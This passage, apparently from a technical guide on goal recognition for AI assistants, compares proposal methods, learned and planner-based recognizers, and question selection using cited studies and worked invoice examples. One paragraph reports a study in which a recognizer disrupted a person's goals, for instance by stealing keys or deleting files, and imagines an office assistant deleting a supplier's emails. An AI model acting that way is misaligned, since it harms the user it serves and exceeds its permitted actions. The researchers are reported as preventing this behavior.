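Rewording the request is the easiest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five variations, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. All five increased the spread of the answers' vectors. With the strongest variations, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified.

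Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. An effective number of 3 means as much variety as three equally common ideas. The share of answers that their labeling could not classify also roughly doubled, which makes the comparison less certain.

If rewording the prompt lowers the most common goal's share from 48 to 35 percent and all the others gain in proportion, a goal with q = 0.02 rises to 0.025. The recognizer then needs 119 draws instead of 149. But the rewording wouldn't help with a goal that the model never proposes. To find such a goal, the prompts should differ in content. For example, we could ask the model, in separate prompts, what an accountant would suspect, what could have gone wrong, and what the user would be doing if the most obvious explanation were false.

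Asking for several goals in one answer looks more promising. In the metaphor experiment, 26 of the 37 things that the models compared time to appeared only in answers offering more than one metaphor. This wasn't a controlled test, because nobody assigned the models to answer this way and most of these answers came from five models. Still, a model that has just written "river" is plausibly less likely to write it again. If each list of ten goals included the duplicate payment with probability 0.15, 19 lists would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. The goals within a list depend on one another, so the builder would have to apply the formula for missed goals to whole lists and could not use Good–Turing on individual goals.

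Using several language models helps less than one might expect from their number. Three models that each propose the goal 2 percent of the time are as likely to propose it at least once in 50 draws each as one such model is in 150. Using several helps when one of them proposes the goal much more often than the others, but the evidence that different models give similar answers is a reason not to count on that. Still, the models are not interchangeable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from 25 models and found that they came from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if the similarity of answers were unrelated to which model wrote them.

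Changing how the model picks its words hasn't been an effective remedy so far. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, and 61 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this was a weak test, because data from the method's own developers show no increase in variety.

A builder can also broaden the proposal distribution by mixing in other sources. Suppose one draw in five comes from the records of past goals, where the duplicate payment has a frequency of 0.1. Its total probability per draw then rises from 0.02 to 0.036, and the recognizer needs 82 draws. Adding the records helps with goals that the language model misses, unless the records lack them too.

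Flattening the distribution moves probability from common goals to rare ones. This works only when there are few rare goals to share the gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues flattened word frequencies to match people's guesses, so their results don't show how much flattening helps find uncommon goals.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

Even a wide set of proposals will miss some goals, and the recognizer should be able to detect when the user has one of them. One way is to add a hypothesis that the user has some other goal. This hypothesis needs a prior, which the builder can estimate from past sessions, and a likelihood. Since the other goal is unknown, the likelihood has to come from something general, such as how often users take each action regardless of their goal.

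Suppose "none of these" has a prior of 0.1, and users in general open the March invoices with probability 0.2 and then filter them by one supplier with probability 0.1. After both actions, the probability of "none of these" falls to about 0.01, because the dispute explains the actions much better than users' average behavior does. This happens even if the user is really looking for a duplicate payment.

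The "none of these" hypothesis can gain probability once the user does something that fits none of the listed goals. Suppose every listed goal gives each later action a probability of 0.05, while the hypothesis gives it 0.2, the rate among users in general. Each action then multiplies the odds of "none of these" by four, and its posterior probability reaches 0.48 after three such actions and 0.78 after four. If the builder instead spread the hypothesis's likelihood evenly over 50 available actions, each would have a probability of 0.02, and the same actions would count against it. So the hypothesis detects a missing goal only when the listed goals predict the actions worse than it does.

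The robot arm uses a simpler version of this check and withdraws when the user's input points away from every listed goal. If two listed goals lie in exactly opposite directions, no input points away from both, so the robot never withdraws. Adding more goals improves coverage but makes this kind of check less sensitive.

### Low rationality as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that detects missing hypotheses by estimating the rationality parameter β, which most recognizers fix in advance. The robot computes a joint posterior over β and what the person wants. If the best estimate of β is low under every hypothesis, the person's behavior looks nearly random under all of them, and the robot concludes that the right hypothesis is probably missing.

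Suppose the user repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which is one unit worse than the other for a given goal. If they pick the better action nine times out of ten, the best estimate of β is ln(9/1), or about 2.2, but if they pick it only half the time, the estimate is ln(5/5), or zero. An estimate near zero for every listed goal would be a warning that the user's actual goal may not be on the list.

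Bobu and colleagues define a hypothesis as a set of weights on features such as distance from a laptop. They fix the overall size of the weights so that β is comparable between hypotheses.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct hypothesis. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three features, the posterior spread over all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β.

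The method failed in a third test, where participants again protected their bodies but started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and from one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The first two clicks in the invoice example have the same problem. A supplier dispute predicts them well, so β would look normal and give the recognizer no sign of a missing goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to get worse as the hypotheses become more expressive, because almost any single input will then fit at least one of them. Many varied inputs would be needed to show that no single hypothesis fits them all.

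*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. The robot starts with a continuous range of possible safety requirements and narrows it after each human correction. If the true requirement lies outside the range, the remaining possibilities eventually shrink to nothing at the range's edge. In practice, the robot reports a probable failure if its estimate is very close to the edge after the maximum number of corrections. This method doesn't carry over directly to a list of office goals because the list has no edge.

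### A missing goal or a clumsy user

A low β can also mean that the user is new to the software, distracted or using an awkward device. Bobu and colleagues found such a case when they asked people to keep the cup close to the table. Under the robot's formula, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One demonstration was too ambiguous to identify the goal, but all 12 together identified it with a reasonably high β. When the feature was missing, pooling the demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest β. So collecting more data is one way to tell a missing feature from imperfect demonstrations.

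A builder can also calibrate β on sessions where the answer is known. Bobu and colleagues did this for physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot during a task. They compared the effort of each push with the smallest effort that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Someone trying to tilt a cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a straight downward push would have lowered it with less effort, so β is low for the height feature. Across corrections from 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature. But those values varied widely because some people were better at correcting the robot than others.

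The base rate matters as much as the calibration. Suppose 10 percent of office sessions have a missing goal, and β is low in 80 percent of these but also in 20 percent of the other sessions. When the assistant sees a low β, the probability of a missing goal is 0.31. For an experienced user whose β is low in 2 percent of the other sessions, the probability is 0.82. The assistant should therefore compare each user's behavior with that user's own past behavior where it can.

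A change of goal is a third explanation. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) keeps several possible subsets of the person's past actions, since some actions may no longer be relevant. If none of these subsets fits any goal it knows, it infers that the person has switched goals. A robot that makes this inference will mistake a missing goal for a switch. The person's later actions can help distinguish the two. After a switch to a known goal, the new actions fit that goal when scored on their own, but if the goal is missing, they still fit no goal on the list.

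When the evidence suggests a missing goal, the recognizer can describe the unexplained actions to the language model and ask for new candidates. A capable model can invent a goal to fit almost any sequence of clicks, so a good fit to those same clicks is weak evidence for the goal. The recognizer should give the new goal a prior that doesn't depend on those clicks, then check whether the goal predicts what the user does next. Until then, a sensible default is to learn nothing from the unexplained actions, as in Bobu and colleagues' approach, where β = 0 for input the robot can't explain and the posterior therefore equals the prior.

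### Finding the source of a wrong answer

To find out why a recognizer got a goal wrong, the builder can take a session whose true goal is known and change one part at a time. Checking the proposals first makes sense because a goal's prior and likelihood have no effect if the goal isn't on the list. The table assumes the user was looking for a duplicate payment. Except in the last row, the user has opened, filtered and sorted the invoices, and the correct posterior for the true goal is 0.67.

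| Check | Result in the invoice example | Source of the error | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the true goal on the list? If not, add it by hand. | Its posterior rises from 0 to 0.67. | Proposal | Vary the prompts, ask for lists, or add goals from past records. If the goal language can't express the goal, extend it. |
| Was it on the list earlier? | It was there after the first click, but resampling removed it. | Too few particles | Use more particles, or propose goals again and score them on all the actions. |
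| Replace the starting weights with frequencies from past records. | Its posterior rises from 0.11 to 0.67. | Prior | Stop using proposal counts as the prior. |
| Compare the predicted actions with what users with this goal did in the past. | The model gives sorting by amount a probability of 0.1, but 80 percent of these users did it. Correcting this raises the posterior from 0.20 to 0.67. | Likelihood | Correct the costs, β or the language model's estimates. |
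| Does another goal still lead when all the parts are correct? | After only the first two clicks, the dispute leads by 0.46 to 0.37. | None: the actions are ambiguous | Wait for more evidence before acting. |

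## Choosing between a learned recognizer and a model-based one

The checks at the end of the last section only work on a recognizer that keeps its prior, likelihoods and list of goals separate. A builder can't run them on a neural network that maps actions straight to a goal, because training mixes all three into one set of weights. But the network usually answers much faster.

### What the network learns

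Amortized inference means training a network once so that it later maps actions to goals without planning for each case. The builder collects N sessions with known goals and adjusts the network to minimize

−(1/N) × Σ ln q(Gᵢ | Oᵢ)

where q(Gᵢ | Oᵢ) is the probability that the network gives the true goal of session i after seeing its actions. With enough sessions and a flexible enough network, the minimum is where q equals the posterior. The network then gives the same answer as Bayes' rule without computing a likelihood.

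But the network's output is the posterior for the mix of goals in its training data. If the three invoice goals were equally common there, the network would give the supplier dispute a probability of 0.82 after the first two clicks, instead of the correct 0.72. The builder can fix this by multiplying each output by the goal's real prior, dividing by its frequency in training, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This correction doesn't work for a goal that never occurred in training, because its frequency there is zero.

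### Scoring facts instead of whole goals

A network with one output per goal can recognize only those goals. Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, partly avoid this limit with GRNet, which has one output per fact. A recurrent network takes the names of the observed actions as input and gives each fact a score between 0 and 1 for whether it is part of the goal. A candidate goal's score is the sum of its facts' scores.

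In their example, an agent picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is to have F on C and C on B. These facts score 0.017 and 1.000, for a total of 1.017. The other candidate is to have G on H and H on F, which score 0.000 and 0.003, for a total of 0.003, so the first goal ranks higher. With 22 blocks there are 506 possible facts, so the network needs 506 outputs, even though the facts could form an enormous number of combinations.

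GRNet can therefore score a combination of facts that never occurred together in training. Chiari and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle facts or actions that were absent from training. If the office starts using a new supplier, GRNet has no output for that supplier's account until someone retrains the network.

The sum is also not a probability. A goal with ten facts that score 0.2 each gets 2.0, which ranks it above a goal with three facts that score 0.6 each, for a total of 1.8. Scoring facts separately loses information about which ones go together. If a user is settling exactly one of two accounts, and either is equally likely, both score 0.5. They would get the same scores if the user decided whether to settle each account independently, with even odds.

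Chiari and colleagues trained their recognizer, GRNet, as a separate network for each of six planning domains, using 55,000 planner-generated examples per domain. With 30 percent of the actions observed, GRNet chose the true goal 53 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 39 to 69 percent for a landmark-based recognizer. With 70 percent observed, GRNet's range was 83 to 96 percent and the landmark-based recognizer's was 76 to 90 percent. The scoring slightly favored the landmark-based recognizer, because its answer counted as correct whenever the set of goals it returned included the true one.

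GRNet took 0.06 seconds per problem on average and the landmark method 1.16 seconds, excluding training. If each training example takes a second of planning, generating the examples takes about 15 hours. At a saving of 1.1 seconds per problem, the network has to solve about 50,000 problems to recover that time. An assistant that runs after every click could reach that number quickly, while a robot that someone uses twice a week might never reach it. However, the delay on each problem often matters more than the total computing time, since the training can run overnight.

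### One value table for each goal

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) requires no recorded sessions, but it does require an environment where a learning program can practice. For each candidate goal, the program tries actions and receives no reward until it reaches the goal, when it receives 100. It builds a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation, discounting rewards by 10 percent for each step of delay.

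The simplest way to recognize a goal is to add up the values each goal's table gives the observed actions and choose the goal with the highest total. Suppose an agent starts three steps from goal A and walks straight to it. A fully learned table for A gives its actions values of 81, 90 and 100, which total 271. If goal B is three steps from the start in the opposite direction, its table gives the same actions a total of only about 178.

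The sum can favor the wrong goal when one goal is much closer than another. If B starts one step away and A ten, the sum is about 220 for B and 130 for A even if the agent walks three steps away from B and toward A. Another of the paper's measures avoids this by turning each table into probabilities for the available actions and comparing these with the action the agent chose. It identified the goal every time when the recognizer saw all the actions and the agent made no mistakes.

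The tests used three domains, with ten problems per domain and setting and four candidate goals in each problem. With a tenth of the steps observed, the probability-based measure had a precision (the share of returned goals that were right) of 0.8 to 0.9. Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method had a precision of 0.25 to 0.42, mainly because it returned several tied goals. But when the researchers hid half the steps and made the agent wander off briefly and come back, the probability-based measure's precision fell to 0.33 in the block-stacking domain, while the simple sum's was 0.95. The paper's headline accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they also count each wrong goal the recognizer leaves out as a correct answer, so a recognizer that returns only one of the four goals, and the wrong one, still scores 50 percent.

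Amado and colleagues point out that learning the tables takes more computation than running a planner for each goal, but it happens only once. They stopped after 500 practice rounds per goal because the tables were already informative enough. But the method can't recognize a goal that has no table, and it would need 1.1 trillion tables for the user with 40 supplier accounts.

### Adding goals without retraining

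One solution is to train a single value function that takes the goal as an input, along with the situation and the action. The builder can then score a new goal by giving it to the function as input. This works only if the new goal can be described in the same terms as the training goals, such as a position on a map, and isn't too different from them.

Another approach is metric learning, which *GRAML* (2025) applies to goal recognition. In metric learning, a network turns each input into a point, and training moves the points for inputs of the same kind closer together and other points farther apart. If each input is the sequence of actions from one session, sessions with the same goal should end up close together. A builder could then add a goal by supplying an example session, and the recognizer would assign each new session the goal of the nearest example.

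An example can represent a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. But the network may be unable to separate two new goals if training never required it to distinguish them. For example, a network trained only on accounting sessions might represent every travel booking almost identically. Someone also has to think of a new goal before they can enter it or find an example of it.

### Language models without special training

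A language model can take new goals as text, with no training on the domain. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested how well this works with four models. Each model received a formal description of a planning domain, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. It had to assign the goals scores that added up to one and return the highest-scoring goal or goals.

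Accuracy in this test is the share of problems where the returned set contains the true goal, so a model that returned every candidate would score 100 percent. Precision also penalizes extra goals, so a model that returns four goals, one of them right, gets a quarter of a point for that problem. If none is right, it gets nothing. The table gives averages over four domains for the landmark method and three of the models.

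| Recognizer | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Precision | Goals returned | Accuracy, all actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 39% | 1.3 | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS | 67% | 28% | 4.9 | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 15% | 4.6 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 16% | 4.1 | 45% | 32% |

With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-5.4 seems to match the landmark method on accuracy only because it returned more than three times as many goals. Its precision of 15 percent is only a little better than the 10 percent or so expected from picking a candidate at random. GPT-4o hardly improved even when it saw every action. The fourth model, a small version of Qwen 3.5, often returned nothing.

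Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, did much better than GPT-5.4, probably because it reasoned more before answering. GPT-OSS wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to give its scores before working through the problem. GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more reasoning.

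The prompt also didn't mention that the list of actions could have gaps, which would be easy to fix. Some models detected that an action was impossible without a missing earlier one, and in one such case this led GPT-OSS to give every goal the same score. The four models are also no longer the most capable, so the results are weak evidence about what current language models can do.

Every problem supplied a list of 2 to about 20 candidate goals, so the test doesn't measure whether the models could have proposed the true goal themselves. Skipping the training also didn't make recognition fast. The landmark method took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 took about 16, and GPT-OSS took around 100 to 130 on the researchers' own computer.

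### Helping without a list of goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that never lists goals. It helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players earn a point for each action that brings the structure closer to the plan and lose a point for each action that takes it further away.

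The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put a block were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version built only 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A single recurrent network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

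- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is;
- how many points the players will probably earn from here on;
- how probable each type of block is at each location in the finished house;
- what the person will probably do next.

The game has 1,100 locations and ten block types (counting air), so the third output is 11,000 probabilities. The assistant doesn't need the probability of any complete house, because points depend on individual blocks. If the network gives wood a probability of 0.7 at an empty location, placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If we ignore later effects, the assistant should place a block whenever its probability is above one half.

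During training, the assistant chooses its actions by tree search. It simulates one of its actions and a likely response from the person, estimates the points, and repeats this from the new situation. After many simulations, it favors the actions that led to the best results. The researchers then train the network to predict which actions the assistant favored after searching, how many points the players earned, what the house looked like and what the person did.

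Predicting a separate probability for each location could cause the same problem as GRNet's separate facts. If the walls are equally likely to be all wood or all stone, each wall location gets a probability of one half for wood and one half for stone, and the 11,000 numbers don't show that the walls will match. The network can make up for this by predicting again after every action, including simulated ones. Once the person places a wooden block, the network can raise the probability of wood along the whole wall.

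In the first test, a simulated person built 1,000 houses that weren't in the training set. Working alone, the simulated person placed or broke an average of 200 blocks per house and completed 71 percent of the house. With the assistant's help, that fell to 158 blocks, and together they completed 80 percent, with the assistant contributing 27 percentage points. The results were just as good without tree search, when the assistant used only the network's own choice of action. So although training required planning, the finished assistant works as a purely learned recognizer.

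This approach depends heavily on how the person is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders, including two trained only to build the house efficiently. These two were far worse at predicting what real people did. The better of them gave people's actions a typical probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.15 for a network that imitated 18 recorded episodes by five people (if the paper's figures use natural logarithms). Assuming near-optimal behavior can therefore lead to poor predictions, although a planner that looks only a few steps ahead might predict people better.

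The final version used a partner that combines imitation with tree search. The assistant reduced this partner's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate people reduced them only to 241.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. The house was also new to the assistants. After a practice round, each person built it alone, with each assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it broke the rest of the extra row.

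The paper's figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals counts the structures that could be goals in principle, but the goals in training and testing all came from one dataset of houses that people had built. The network could learn from these that houses have walls, roofs and floors, and the tests show that what it learned carries over to new houses. They don't show what would happen if someone built something else, such as a bridge or a statue of an animal. The network can represent such a structure as an arrangement of blocks, but it might still add a roof.

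### What each approach requires

GRNet's speed advantage over a planner-based recognizer grows with the number of candidate goals. GRNet processes the actions once and then only adds up a few numbers for each goal, while a planner-based recognizer plans for each goal separately. AssistanceZero doesn't need a list of candidate goals.

The approaches differ most in what they require when a goal is new.

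| Recognizer | New combination of known facts | New kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-based | Nothing | A definition of the fact and of the actions that change it |
| GRNet | Nothing | New examples and retraining |
| Value tables | A new table | A new practice environment and new tables |
| Zero-shot language model | A line in the prompt | A description in the prompt |
| AssistanceZero | Nothing, if it resembles the training goals | A new simulator and retraining |

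None of the experiments in this section measured calibration, meaning whether goals given a probability of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. There is reason to expect a network trained with the formula above to be well calibrated on sessions like those in its training data, but not on unusual ones. Value-table totals and sums like GRNet's must be converted before they can be used as probabilities. A planner's posterior is already a probability distribution, but its accuracy depends on the assumed prior, costs and β. With either kind of recognizer, the builder of an assistant that acts above a threshold of 0.8 needs to check its calibration on real sessions.

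A planner is easier to inspect, because a programmer can look up the costs it used. A language model gives reasons, but in the zero-shot test GPT-4o's reasons often contradicted its scores. In one case it favored a goal because of two blocks that appeared neither in the observed actions nor earlier in its explanation. AssistanceZero's predictions would be easy to display as a see-through preview of the house. A user could then spot a mistake before the assistant built it, but the preview wouldn't show what caused the mistake.

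### A network that proposes and a planner that checks

A builder can use a network to find a few good candidate goals and a planner to test them. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built such a system for a simulated home, where a helper must work out what someone is doing and assist them. The tasks, which include setting a table and filling a dishwasher, have 661 possible goals in all.

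1. The network compares the current state of the home with its state at the start and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, the system discards every proposal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action.
4. When no proposals remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new ones.

In one episode, the person walks toward the dishwasher, so the system drops goals that involve apples or salmon, which are elsewhere. When the person takes a fork, the remaining goals all involve setting a table, and the helper goes to fetch a plate. The system can't tell which table until the person heads for the kitchen table two steps later.

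The network's proposals already reflect everything visible in the current state, and the planner checks them only against later actions, so the system doesn't count the same evidence twice. But it loses some evidence each time it starts again. If the person looked into a cabinet and took nothing, the state of the home is almost unchanged, so the network can't use that action as evidence.

Like Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test, the check can eliminate the right goal after a single unexpected action. Having several proposals with the same goal but different plans makes this less likely.

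Puig and colleagues tested the helper on 100 episodes in two apartments that it hadn't seen in training. It saved more time than every alternative except a helper that was told the goal. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made the inferences much worse, and removing the planner's check significantly reduced the time saved. However, the same built-in planner generated the simulated person's actions and the helper's predictions of them, which makes the check unusually reliable.

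A study with ten people partly addresses this concern. The helper did about as well with them as with the simulated person on the same ten episodes, although so small a sample could reveal only a large difference. The study doesn't establish how well the system handles new goals, because most of the test goals had probably occurred in training. The training set had 6,000 episodes, and there were only 661 goals.

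If the network never proposes the true goal, the planner may repeatedly reject all 20 proposals. A builder should count how often this happens, since repeated rejection suggests that the true goal is missing from the proposals or that the planner predicts people's behavior badly.

### Conditions that favor each

A trained network works well when the same kinds of goals come up constantly, the software rarely changes, and the assistant has to respond between clicks. It also needs a lot of training data, and few offices have enough sessions with known goals to supply it. In one domain, GRNet was right less than 40 percent of the time when Chiari and colleagues trained it on 11,000 examples, and more than 60 percent of the time when they trained it on 33,000.

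A builder without enough records can generate examples with a planner, as Chiari and colleagues did. But this requires the same model of the domain that a planner-based recognizer needs, so the gain is mostly speed. The network also learns the planner's mistakes. If users sometimes take detours but the planner never generates them, the network will have no examples of detours to learn from.

A planner is the better choice when the rules of the software are known, records are scarce and new goals appear often. It is also better when somebody has to explain a wrong inference afterward. AssistanceZero's approach fits tasks where the goal has many small parts and the assistant can earn credit for each one. Laying out a spreadsheet might qualify, but resolving a supplier dispute probably doesn't, because partly resolving it is of little use.

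For the office assistant, a hybrid seems best. The network can handle the common goals quickly, while the planner checks its proposals and the builder adds candidates from a language model when none of those proposals fits. Before relying on the network alone, the builder should train it without any of the sessions for one particular goal, then run it on those sessions. If the network confidently names some other goal, the assistant still needs the planner's check.

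## Asking questions and choosing observations to narrow the goals

Even a recognizer with the right candidate goals and good likelihoods can rate two goals almost equally probable, because the user's actions fit both. The assistant can then wait for more actions, look for evidence itself, or ask the user. All three take time or attention, so it helps to estimate how useful an answer will be before asking.

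### Expected information gain

The usual estimate starts from entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a posterior in bits:

H = Σ P(g) × log₂(1 / P(g))

where the sum runs over the goals. A single certain goal has an entropy of zero, and eight equally likely goals have an entropy of 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

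EIG = H(before) − Σ P(y) × H(after answer y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

With eight equally likely goals, a question that splits them in half leaves four whatever the answer. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. A question about one particular goal gets a "yes" only one time in eight. A "no" leaves seven goals, with an entropy of 2.81 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.54 bits.

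In the invoice example, the posterior after the first two clicks is 0.13 for the tax return, 0.15 for the budget and 0.72 for the dispute, which gives an entropy of about 1.14 bits. Suppose the assistant asks, "Is this about one supplier's bill?", and only a user in a dispute would say yes. A "yes" shows that the goal is the dispute, and a "no" leaves the other two goals at nearly even odds. The expected gain is about 0.86 bits, the most any yes-or-no question about these three goals can provide.

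### When an answer is worth the interruption

The answer to a question can reveal a lot about the goal without changing what the assistant should do. The value of an answer is the expected benefit of the best help after hearing it, minus the expected benefit of the best help without it. A question is worth asking only if this value exceeds the burden of interrupting the person.

Suppose the assistant can prepare either a tax form or a spreadsheet of the supplier's invoices, which is useful for a dispute or a budget. The right help is worth 10 points to the user, and the wrong help is worth nothing. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should prepare the spreadsheet, which is the right help 87 percent of the time.

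| Question | Expected information | Help after "yes" | Help after "no" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this about one supplier's bill? | 0.86 bits | Spreadsheet | Spreadsheet | 0 |
| Is this for the tax return? | 0.55 bits | Tax form | Spreadsheet | 1.3 points |

The first question provides more information, but the assistant prepares the spreadsheet whatever the user answers, because even after a "no" the budget is still slightly more probable than the tax return. If an interruption subtracts one point, only the second question is worth asking. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask the first one and waste the user's time.

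The user's next few actions may also reveal the answer without a question. If the user is about to open a tax form, asking now gets the answer only a few seconds sooner.

### Deciding when and where to look

Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, studied a recognizer that has its own work to do and must decide when to observe the person it is supposed to help. They modeled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

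In one simulation, a target walks along a corridor toward one of 21 doors, which only the recognizer can open. The recognizer earns 10 points for each step it spends on its own work. If it looks at the target instead, it loses 2 points and a step of work. It earns 100 points for opening the right door when the target has reached it, and loses 100 for any other attempt to open a door.

Under the best policy, the recognizer does its own work for the first few steps, because an early look would reveal little about which door the target wants, and then it looks. If the target is waiting at a door, the recognizer opens it. Otherwise, it goes back to work and checks again later. This policy averaged 205 points, compared with 157 for ignoring the target and 68 for attending only to the target. A recognizer that could always see the target without having to look averaged 223, so choosing a few good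 moments to look achieved most of the benefit of constant observation. However, the solver couldn't handle more than about 6,000 states, and any realistic office has far more.

Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in a paper also called *Active Goal Recognition*, use landmarks, the facts that every plan for a goal requires, to choose what to check.

1. Find the landmarks of each candidate goal.
2. Pick landmarks that as few other candidates as possible share.
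3. Have a planner work out how the recognizer can check one of them.
4. Carry out the check and give the result to an ordinary goal recognizer.

In their example, the police are looking for a fugitive who may leave the city by plane, train or bus. Every route to the airport passes the library, so the planner sends a drone there. If the drone finds the fugitive, the recognizer rules out the train and the bus. This inference is reliable only if the fugitive takes a shortest route, since someone heading for the station could also pass the library on a detour.

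Shvo and McIlraith tested the method on 15 problems in each of seven planning domains. They measured the share of the actor's actions remaining when the recognizer settled on the true goal. Active checks raised this share from 66 to 79 percent in a domain where an actor breaks into servers. The largest gain in any domain was from 44 to 66 percent, and the smallest, in the fugitive domain, was from 85 to 90 percent.

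These gains are probably overstated. The actors followed optimal plans, and a check could find a landmark only if the true goal required it, so a positive result never pointed to the wrong goal. The comparison also left out the time the checks would take.

A recognizer that can act may also interfere. In a separate test, Shvo and McIlraith gave it disruptive actions such as stealing keys and deleting files. Unless they prohibited interference, the planner ruled out goals by making them impossible whenever it could. An office assistant could rule out a dispute in the same way by deleting the supplier's emails. Shvo and McIlraith prevented such interference by removing every action that would change a landmark of any candidate goal.

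Learning that a user has not done something can also be informative. Suppose that by now 70 percent of users in a dispute would have opened the supplier's contract, compared with 10 percent of other users. If the assistant checks and finds the contract unopened, the probability of a dispute falls from 0.72 to 0.46.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of treating a failure to see an agent as evidence about its goal. A recognizer with a limited field of view moves around a grid, looking for an agent heading for one of three goals. It keeps a probability for each combination of goal and location, so an empty view makes some goals less probable. A passive recognizer that learned only from sightings did worse on the same sequences of observations in every setting.

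The recognizer chose its moves either by heading for the agent's most probable location or by planning ahead with tree search. On a large grid where the agent started far away, the first, simpler method identified the goal 60 percent of the time, and tree search 30 percent. Tree search looked only about four steps ahead there, which was often too few to reach a sighting of the agent. This is a reason to try a simple rule before a more elaborate planner. In all these simulations, the true goal was among the three candidates and the agent ignored the recognizer. People, however, may act differently if they know an assistant is checking on them.

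### Asking about part of a plan

In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) ask about a part that many explanations share, because when a recognizer has thousands of explanations, asking whether a particular one is right will almost always get a "no".

One study used records from a virtual chemistry lab, where students had to find out which of four substances react. Some students mixed the substances in pairs, and others put all four in one flask. A student who has mixed A with B could be using either method. After seven actions, the plan-recognition program had an average of 11,759 possible explanations, because each action could belong to several plans or be a mistake.

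Each explanation is a set of plans, some of them unfinished, and each question asks whether the student intends a particular plan. The answers have different effects:

- After a "yes", the recognizer keeps every explanation with a plan that could still develop into the same finished plan as the one it asked about.
- After a "no", it discards every explanation that contains this plan or a more detailed version of it.

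Suppose the student answers yes when asked about mixing all four substances in one flask. An explanation that so far includes only mixing A with B has to stay, because its plan may still expand to include all four. Mirsky and colleagues prove that, if the answers are true, these rules never discard an explanation that could develop into the correct one.

The table shows the average number of questions that each way of choosing them needed before no further question could narrow the set.

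| How the recognizer chose questions | After 5 actions | After 6 actions | After 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected entropy | 13.4 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Most probable plan | 14.7 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| At random | 24.0 | 36.3 | 27.8 |

After seven actions, choosing questions by entropy saved more than nine questions compared with choosing at random, but less than one compared with asking about the most probable plan. Experts had labeled the correct explanation in 35 records, and the program took its answers from those labels rather than from students.

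The entropy rule also had a significant lead over the other rules during the first five questions, which matters more in practice because few students would put up with 18. In a second, simulated domain, about 30 percent of the explanations remained no matter what the recognizer asked, because the questions couldn't distinguish them.

### Questions from language models

A language model can write questions that no designer prepared, but it may choose poorly among them. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) therefore have GPT-4 suggest eight yes-or-no questions at a time and judge which answers would be consistent with each candidate goal. Code then computes the expected entropy for each question and picks one.

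They tested this on 150 shopping tasks, in each of which the shopper wanted one of ten similar products. The method found the product more often after three questions than two ways of prompting GPT-4 directly did after four. However, the shopper was played by another copy of GPT-4, which probably interpreted the questions much as the first one did, whereas real shoppers might not know whether they want a "lightweight formula".

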